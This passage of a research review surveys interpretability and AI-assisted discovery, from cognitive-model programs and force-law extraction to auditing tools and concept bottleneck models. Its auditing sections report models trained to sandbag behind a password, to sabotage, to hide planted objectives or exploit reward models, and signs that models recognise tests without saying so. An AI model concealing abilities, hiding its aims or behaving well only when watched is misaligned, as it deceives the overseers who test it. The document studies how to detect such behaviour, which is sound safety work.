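Researchers can also have a language model write candidate theories. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and an evolutionary algorithm favours those that score best. For each of three species, the programs it found predicted choices better than the best existing theory. But an earlier report on rats, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), found that a simple neural network still predicted significantly better than the programs.

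In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) closed most of that gap with a method called DataDIVER. It first searches for the most accurate program, then looks for simpler programs that stay above a chosen level of accuracy. On five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, the most accurate programs did about as well as recurrent networks overall, though they did better on three datasets and worse on the human one.

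These programs were hard to read. On a measure based on the number of variables and operations, they were nearly 13 times as complex as the theories that specialists had written by hand. The simplest programs that kept at least half of the best program's advantage over those theories were only about 60% as complex as the theories, but no program this simple has yet matched the network.

Even so, the simpler programs produced some surprising predictions. The human task again offered four options worth 1 to 100 points. According to the programs, people replace an option's value with its latest reward instead of averaging its rewards, while the values of the other three options drift towards the recent average reward. Suppose someone chooses A twice and gets 90 points, then 50. The value of A is now 50, whatever came before, but the 90 has raised the average and therefore the values of the other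 options. A high reward two or more choices ago should make people more likely to switch, whereas the usual theory predicts the opposite. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it.

Two of the programs also contained an unusual rule about habit, in which a single different choice erases the tendency to repeat the old one. These programs predict that beyond a certain length, a longer run of one choice makes people less likely to return to it after breaking the run, and the data showed the same pattern.

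Of all the cases, these programs have the best claim to be new explicit models, but Kasenberg and colleagues confirmed the predictions in existing data. New experiments would be a stronger test. Previous studies had already suggested that people rely on memory of recent rewards in this kind of task. A language model wrote the programs, drawing on ideas from the scientific literature. They did not come from inside the recurrent networks, which served only as a standard of accuracy. Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as candidate hypotheses, because a program can predict an animal's choices without describing what happens in its brain.

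### From a trained network to a force law

In physics, researchers have extracted formulas from the trained network itself. Symbolic regression struggles with a whole network because the number of possible formulas is enormous. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search easier by applying it to the parts of a graph network. Such a network represents each object as a node with a list of properties v. In a typical design, one part computes a message for each pair of objects, and another adds up the messages to predict what happens to each object:

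mᵢⱼ = φₑ(vᵢ, vⱼ)

v′ᵢ = φᵥ(vᵢ, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ)

If the objects are planets, the message can represent the force between two of them. Cranmer and colleagues trained the network to use as few numbers as possible in its internal representations, then searched for a formula for each part of the network. The method recovered known force laws. On a detailed simulation of dark matter, it also produced a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures. The extracted formulas worked better than the network on data unlike the training data.

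*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* later used the same approach on the real motions of the Sun, planets and moons and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. These rediscoveries are good tests because the right answer is known. Only the dark matter formula gave physicists a model they did not already have, and it describes a regularity in a simulation, which is a smaller achievement than a new law of nature.

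### How much of the answer did the researchers supply?

A graph network computes something for each pair of objects and adds up the results, which is how gravitational forces combine, so one could object that the researchers had already built in much of Newton's theory. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits had no such structure, and symbolic regression on its predictions gave a different wrong formula for each sample.

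The same objection applies in psychology. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that the equation inside their units may limit which strategies a tiny network can represent. Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues found that their search produced better programs when the prompt described the dataset and suggested a reinforcement learning framework.

Some evidence suggests that these choices do not determine the result. Ji-An and colleagues fitted their networks to simulated decisions from both reinforcement learning and Bayesian agents, and the same design matched each. Eckstein and colleagues replaced the standard equation with networks that could have learned a very different rule, but did not. The programs from DataDIVER often differed from the theories that specialists had written. Most previous models of the monkey task treat novelty as a temporary bonus added to an option's expected reward, but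 eight of the nine simplified programs tracked novelty separately. The agreement among these programs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same language model edited the programs in every run.

The objection is strong against any claim that a network discovered the general form of a theory, such as forces that add up in pairs, but weaker against a specific prediction that the data could have contradicted. For example, neither reinforcement learning nor the programming language implies that an old reward should make people switch, and the standard theory predicts that it should not.

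### Teaching grandmasters

Chess researchers have tried to extract new ideas while assuming very little about their form. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations, although its training included no human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network and detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may encode familiar ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

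Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for the unfamiliar ideas. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation after t moves of the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a worse one. The method looks for a vector v with few non-zero numbers such that

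v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

In other words, v should represent something that the better plan has more of throughout. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

Schut and colleagues then kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had not already learned it but could learn it from examples. They also required that the concept's vector be easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

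Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
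| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With so few puzzles, some of the differences may come from chance or from easier puzzles in the second set.

The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for the kind of counterintuitive move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who routinely search for such moves. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they controlled for general learning by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved more with examples of the concept than with the random positions. The grandmasters' test had no such comparison, so it is only weak evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

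The concepts are also hard to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to that same square. The pawn's new position weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive ends, but concede that its similarity to another puzzle based on the same concept is not immediately clear. A player can study the examples, but nobody has yet turned the concept into a rule for finding the right move in a new position.

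## Does looking inside a model help people test it?

People can measure how well AlphaZero plays without understanding its concepts, and developers can learn a lot about a language model by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. Studying activations takes more work and requires access to the model's weights, so its value for testing depends on what it adds to these simpler methods.

### Testing from the outside

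CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, was an early method for organising such tests. Developers list the abilities a language system should have, such as handling negation, and write cases for each one. Some cases have a known right answer, while others check how the answer changes when the input is edited. For example, changing the city named in a review should not turn a positive verdict negative. Scoring each ability separately can expose a weakness that doesn't show in the overall score.

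A test suite covers only the problems that someone thought to look for. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that models trained on popular datasets could often tell whether one sentence implied another when given only one of the two. People often discover such shortcuts by chance or intuition. Lee and colleagues argue that studying a model's internals could reveal these shortcuts more directly, but only if claims about those internals are falsifiable, hold up on new data and make predictions.

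Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the article for "doctor" has to be masculine or feminine, and chooses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron that determines the choice. If all the doctors in their examples are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could be responding to the profession, which would suggest a bias, or to male gender, which would not. The researchers would need sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs to tell which.

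### Explanations as predictions

Editing the prompt is a direct way to test an explanation. If a model chooses answer B after the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favours B, a tester can remove the mention and run the model again. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by counterfactual simulatability, a standard from a 2023 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues. By this standard, an explanation is good if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on changed inputs. For example, "The model followed the professor" is useful if it helps observers predict whether the answer will change without the mention.

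Researchers can measure how much an explanation helps predict a model's response to an edited prompt. They compare predictions made from the transcript alone with predictions made from the transcript and the explanation, and call the improvement uplift. This requires knowing how the model responded to the edited prompt, but not the true cause of its behaviour. However, an explanation could predict behaviour well and still misdescribe the computation inside the network.

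### Activations described in words

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models:

- The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z.
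- The reconstructor receives only z and computes an activation ĥ.

Training reduces the average squared error between the two activations:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the quality of the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), also called R². Always guessing the average activation scores 0.

Both models started as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor kept only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations. At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers first fine-tuned both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main phase, reinforcement learning rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that helped the reconstructor approximate the original activation, while the reconstructor learned to use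 them better. FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False details are a bigger problem. The descriptions often mention names or quotations that do not appear in the text, and this did not improve with training. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text, but they had no similar way to check claims about what the model was "thinking".

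The researchers also used the reconstructor to change the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model would rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

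In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, as though the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

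Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Such a model might behave well only because it is being observed. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never voiced suspicion. They also appeared on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the measure tracks something real. The percentages themselves are less informative, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. On a test about blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it openly.

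### Audits by people

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The model in that game had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. This result shows that people can find a hidden objective, but the count alone doesn't show how much tools for looking inside the model helped.

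*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which investigators did badly at finding models that conceal their abilities during tests. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the two sandbagging models. Using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception, they classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and flagging all three harmless ones.

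The probes did better than the methods that used only inputs and outputs. They gave the right signal for one sandbagging model on many tasks, but the distracting habits also triggered them, and the blue team found the results hard to trust. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. One blue team and five models are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but the most effective method in the game was changing the weights, not reading activations.

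Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the sabotage models had not been trained in concealment, and the result doesn't show how much the person and the agent each contributed.

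### Audits by AI agents

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Researchers have therefore turned to AI agents, which can start the same investigation afresh many times with different tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post by Anthropic researchers, reports that an agent won the game from Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses and lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so a tool may help agents but not people, or the reverse.

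Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both important to the agents' success. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders helped only when the autoencoders' training data included the documents used to plant the hidden objective. These documents described a fictional Oxford study of 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The autoencoders may therefore have worked largely as another way to search the training data.

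Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA without those documents and gave it to agents in a new version of the game. Without access to the training data, agents found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The NLA helped them connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, but it did not help them find many more of those habits. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the fictional study, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

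*AuditBench* tests many more cases, using 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

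| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many chosen openings for the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote the large batches of prompts. Without this help, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat.

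The effect of internal tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When the model had learned it from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. When models had learned the behaviour from example conversations, the tools made little difference or slightly lowered the success rate.

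Looking inside the model helped a lot in some cases. An agent using ordinary chat found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14. But two of the methods that used large batches of prompts reached 15 without access to the model's internals.

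Agents also failed to use good evidence. One planted behaviour was to write code that passed specific test cases without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. More capable agents might make better use of the same tools.

### Behaviour nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues moved from planted behaviours to the mistakes and oddities that models already have. Their study, published in August 2026, introduced CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. The procedure has four steps:

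1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 answers to each.
2. Have an AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

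In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. For randomNum(10, 2), the result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

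Other edits also suggested that Gemma was relying on the usual meaning of "max" and "min" rather than on the calculation. Changing the parameter names to "upper" and "lower" reduced the error rate to about 57%, while adding a comment that explained what the parameters did reduced it only to 73%. Removing the rest of the code barely changed the original error rate.

Karvonen and colleagues used the measured effects of the edits as the truth, rather than the investigator's explanations, because many of those were probably incomplete. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out edits with changes between those two values. The false claims are not easy to spot, because they come from edits that the investigator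 had considered worth trying.

A second AI agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always received the transcript, and in some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

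| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions, and two made them clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the agents could make more tool calls. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either. All four authors had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

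The tools did influence the agents' answers. The NLA changed 16% of Opus 4.8's answers on true claims and 10% on false ones, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one conversation, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for a different tool, and changing that value stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that the default value didn't matter.

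Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of such experiments to predict their own behaviour, which worked much better than adding tools. Two Qwen models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score on new claims. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The improvement is therefore not evidence that a model can use knowledge of its own internals that an outsider lacks. Training the models to write explanations was less successful because confident but wrong explanations misled the stronger predictors.

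### Why planted behaviour is different

A planted behaviour can leave a trace inside the model that looks out of place. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can look at which concepts are active when the model begins its answer and pick one that appears nowhere in the conversation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that its tool beat other interpretability methods on all the tests of this kind in the paper. In the case of randomNum, however, the cause is visible in the prompt. An investigator can read "max" and "min" there, but needs to know whether they matter.

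This convincingly explains part of the difference, but planted behaviour does not always favour internal tools. In *AuditBench*, internal tools gave no overall benefit on the models trained more strongly not to confess. How researchers plant a behaviour may matter as much as whether they plant it.

CHIVE also allowed only tools that read the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and swapping activations because these would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their finding therefore provides little evidence about interchange interventions, which earlier researchers used to show that Llama adds before converting the sum into a month. How high a score is possible is also unclear, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

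Anyone who can run the model could answer CHIVE's questions by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues present CHIVE as practice for questions that a simple edit can't answer, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. They consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones. That is reasonable, but the harder questions may be more like the planted secrets than the randomNum case, because the relevant concept would again be missing from the transcript.

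Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers need NLAs even to generate hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, including the switch to Russian, to older Claude models without giving the causes. For every behaviour, the models named the right cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and may have included the most telling details. An investigator would also still have to work out which guess was right.

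### Do explanations help people?

The tests with *AuditBench* and CHIVE measured whether tools help AI agents. Experiments with people have mostly used simpler explanations, such as highlighting the parts of an input that influenced a decision. Developers often score these explanations by correctness, which is how closely they match what the model relied on. They often assume that people understand the model better when the score is higher.

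Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption with 200 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026). The participants looked at graphs of artificial data and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. Each graph had a highlighted region meant to show which part the AI had used. This region overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Everyone did 20 practice rounds with feedback and then 20 test rounds without it.

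People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using, so predicting well did not always mean understanding the rule. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct.

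The artificial task kept people from relying on prior knowledge, but it also makes the result harder to apply to language models, where an explanation may be a paragraph of text and the person may know the subject well. The result is still a good reason not to treat a small gain in correctness as a gain in understanding.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, published in June 2025, ask how much an explanation could improve a decision. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and doing nothing scores 0.5. If 40% of patients have the disease and the doctor knows nothing else, the best policy is never to do a biopsy, for an average score of 0.5. Now suppose an X-ray divides the patients into two equal groups with risks of 70% and 10%. Doing a biopsy only in the first group scores

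½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6

so the X-ray is worth 0.1. If a computer calculates an explanation from the X-ray and its own prediction, the explanation contains nothing that was not already there. Guo and colleagues prove that it can't improve the score of an ideal decision-maker who has both:

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

Here R is the best achievable average score, so an explanation can help only because real people do not extract everything from the information they have. The ideal decision-maker also knows how often each combination of evidence and outcome occurs. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model does not, so the proof does not rule out explanations that help by teaching the auditor how the model generally behaves.

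Guo and colleagues propose measuring three quantities. The theoretical value is the most that the available information could improve decisions. The human-complementary value is how much of that improvement people are not already achieving. The behavioural value is how much their decisions improve when they receive the explanation. On a set of real medical records and chest X-rays, the theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score without any information, so there was room for an explanation to help. If the theoretical value is close to zero, there is little point in testing explanations on the task.

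The behavioural evidence so far is discouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. But the people in these studies were using a model's advice rather than auditing the model, and an auditor may not need the same information as a doctor deciding on a biopsy.

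## Can people correct a model through its concepts and explanations?

If a medical model also outputs the findings it bases a diagnosis on, a doctor can correct a wrong finding and have the model recompute the diagnosis. People can also mark the parts of an input that a model should not rely on, and developers can use those marks to retrain the model. Both approaches work only if the model uses each concept as people understand it.

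### Concepts between input and answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One part, g, takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space". The other part, f, receives only that list and computes the answer:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn an ordinary network into such a model. Developers resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, then train each neuron to match its concept. The training data therefore needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answers.

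Suppose that f grades arthritis in the knee from 0 to 3 with the formula

grade = 1 × spur + 2 × narrowing

where each concept runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). For one X-ray, g outputs 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing, so the grade is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0, and the grade falls to 0.4. The radiologist can also experiment. Setting narrowing to 1 would raise the grade to 2, which reveals how strongly the model's answer depends on that concept.

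The correction changes a value inside the model, and f does not have to describe what causes arthritis. If swelling accompanies the disease without causing it, correcting the model's value for swelling can still make the predicted grade more accurate.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** train g to predict the concepts, and train f separately on the true concepts.
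- **Sequential:** train g first, then train f on g's predictions.
- **Joint:** train both at once to minimise L = L_answer + λ L_concepts.

In joint training, a smaller λ lets the concepts move further from their labels when that improves the answer.

The first test used 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists use for grading. The typical error (root mean square) on the 0–3 scale was 0.44 for an ordinary network and 0.42 to 0.44 for the three bottleneck models, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where the ordinary network got 17.5% wrong, the joint model 19.9% and the other two about 24%.

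Koh and colleagues then replaced the model's predictions for two of the ten knee concepts with the true values, and the error fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctor took part in the experiment. The true values came from the dataset's labels, and the researchers had worked out beforehand which concepts to correct first.

### When people make the corrections

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied corrections made by people rather than by a perfect corrector. Twelve doctors with experience in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They had a second opinion from a concept bottleneck model, which was right for 70% of the images. The doctors could move a slider for each of the model's 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" or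 "scale", and see how its diagnosis changed.

Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis, and the model's accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell. Doctors who used the sliders were right in their own diagnoses 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not, but with so few participants this difference is not evidence that the sliders helped.

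In a larger study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with advice from a model. The model's concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. One version of the model recommended the best move 98.9% of the time in testing, the other 81.3%. Of the 52 players who had sliders for changing the concepts, 23 used them. Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves for which they had changed a concept and 77.1% of the others. Using the sliders did not significantly improve their play, but displaying the concepts did help. Without sliders, players who could see the concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time with the better model, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only its advice. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%.

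Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weight concepts differently from people. In the knee example, a doctor who corrected the value for bone spurs would see little benefit if f depended almost entirely on narrowing. They also argue that the sliders helped doctors judge how far to trust the model. When doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time, well above its 70% accuracy. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its original diagnosis only 65.6% of the time. But doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may have used them because the diagnosis already looked wrong.

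### Penalising the wrong reasons

Correcting a concept fixes one answer but doesn't change the model, so the model will make the same mistake on the next X-ray. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) instead corrects the model during training. The paper cites a model that learned from hospital records to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care, so more records from the same hospitals would not have corrected the error.

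In their method, a person marks the parts of each input that should not affect the answer. The mark A(n,d) is 1 if feature d is irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σ y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log ŷ(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

Here y(n,k) is 1 if k is the right class for example n, ŷ(n,k) is the probability that the network gives that class, and the θᵢ are its weights. The term without a λ rewards right answers, and the λ₂ term keeps the weights small. The λ₁ term makes the correction by pushing the derivative towards zero wherever a person has placed a mark. The derivative measures how much the network's log probabilities would change if feature d changed slightly.

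One could instead reward sensitivity to the relevant features, but nobody knows how large that sensitivity should be. When a network already assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, small changes even in features that matter barely affect its output.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that normally scores 96% on such digits scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its normal level. In a simpler task with two equally good rules, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, provided every training batch included some of them.

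Choosing λ₁ is hard because developers usually tune such settings on held-out data, which often contains the same shortcut, so networks that use the shortcut score better. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the penalty about as large as the term for right answers. If λ₁ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects that penalising wrong reasons does not necessarily teach a model the right ones. It argues that people can point out the right reasons more easily than they can list every possible mistake, and that developers who know of a shortcut should remove it from the data. Removal is clearly better for a grey square, but it is harder to justify for asthma, which is medical information that a good model needs. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to deletion partly because people's marks may be imprecise.

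The objection is stronger when nobody knows all the shortcuts. For that case, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, penalising each one for relying on the features its predecessors used most. An expert then chooses among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network reached normal accuracy without a person marking any features, but some later networks used the squares again.

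### Correcting in a loop

In explanatory interactive learning, a program selects some of the model's decisions and shows them to a person with explanations, such as highlighted regions of an image. The person corrects the explanations, the program updates the model, and the cycle repeats. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) applied this method to plant research. The initial model's explanations made no biological sense, and a scientist's corrections made the model more trustworthy with little loss of accuracy.

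When a model improves after such a loop, the cause may be the extra training rather than the person's judgement. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) tests a method in which a teacher compares each original image with an altered version and decides whether the altered one should join the training data. As a control, it includes a teacher that decides at random. But in most of the experiments, the teacher is another network, trained on data without the shortcut, and people take part in only a few.

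People's corrections may also depend on which mistakes they see first. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested this with 713 participants in two experiments. The participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box where an AI had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, and 60% of the AI's boxes were right. For one group, the share of right boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed constant. In all three groups, the participants' final boxes covered 75% or 76% of the correct area on average. Order had its clearest effect on difficult images where the AI's box was wrong. On these images, the final boxes of people who had seen most of the mistakes early overlapped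 with the AI's boxes by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups, so they relied on the AI slightly less.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the AI had been updated in between. The AI's accuracy in the first session did not affect how closely they followed it in the second, and their boxes again covered the same share of the correct area (78%) in every group.

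Order therefore seems to be a minor problem, at least for a task as familiar as finding faces. Image difficulty mattered much more. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the correct area on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. They also did worse when the AI's box was wrong (69%) than when it was right (80%), so their feedback was less accurate when the AI needed correcting. Pesenti and colleagues used a fictitious AI and didn't retrain a model, so the experiments can't show how much such errors would harm a real one.

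### Removing a concept for good

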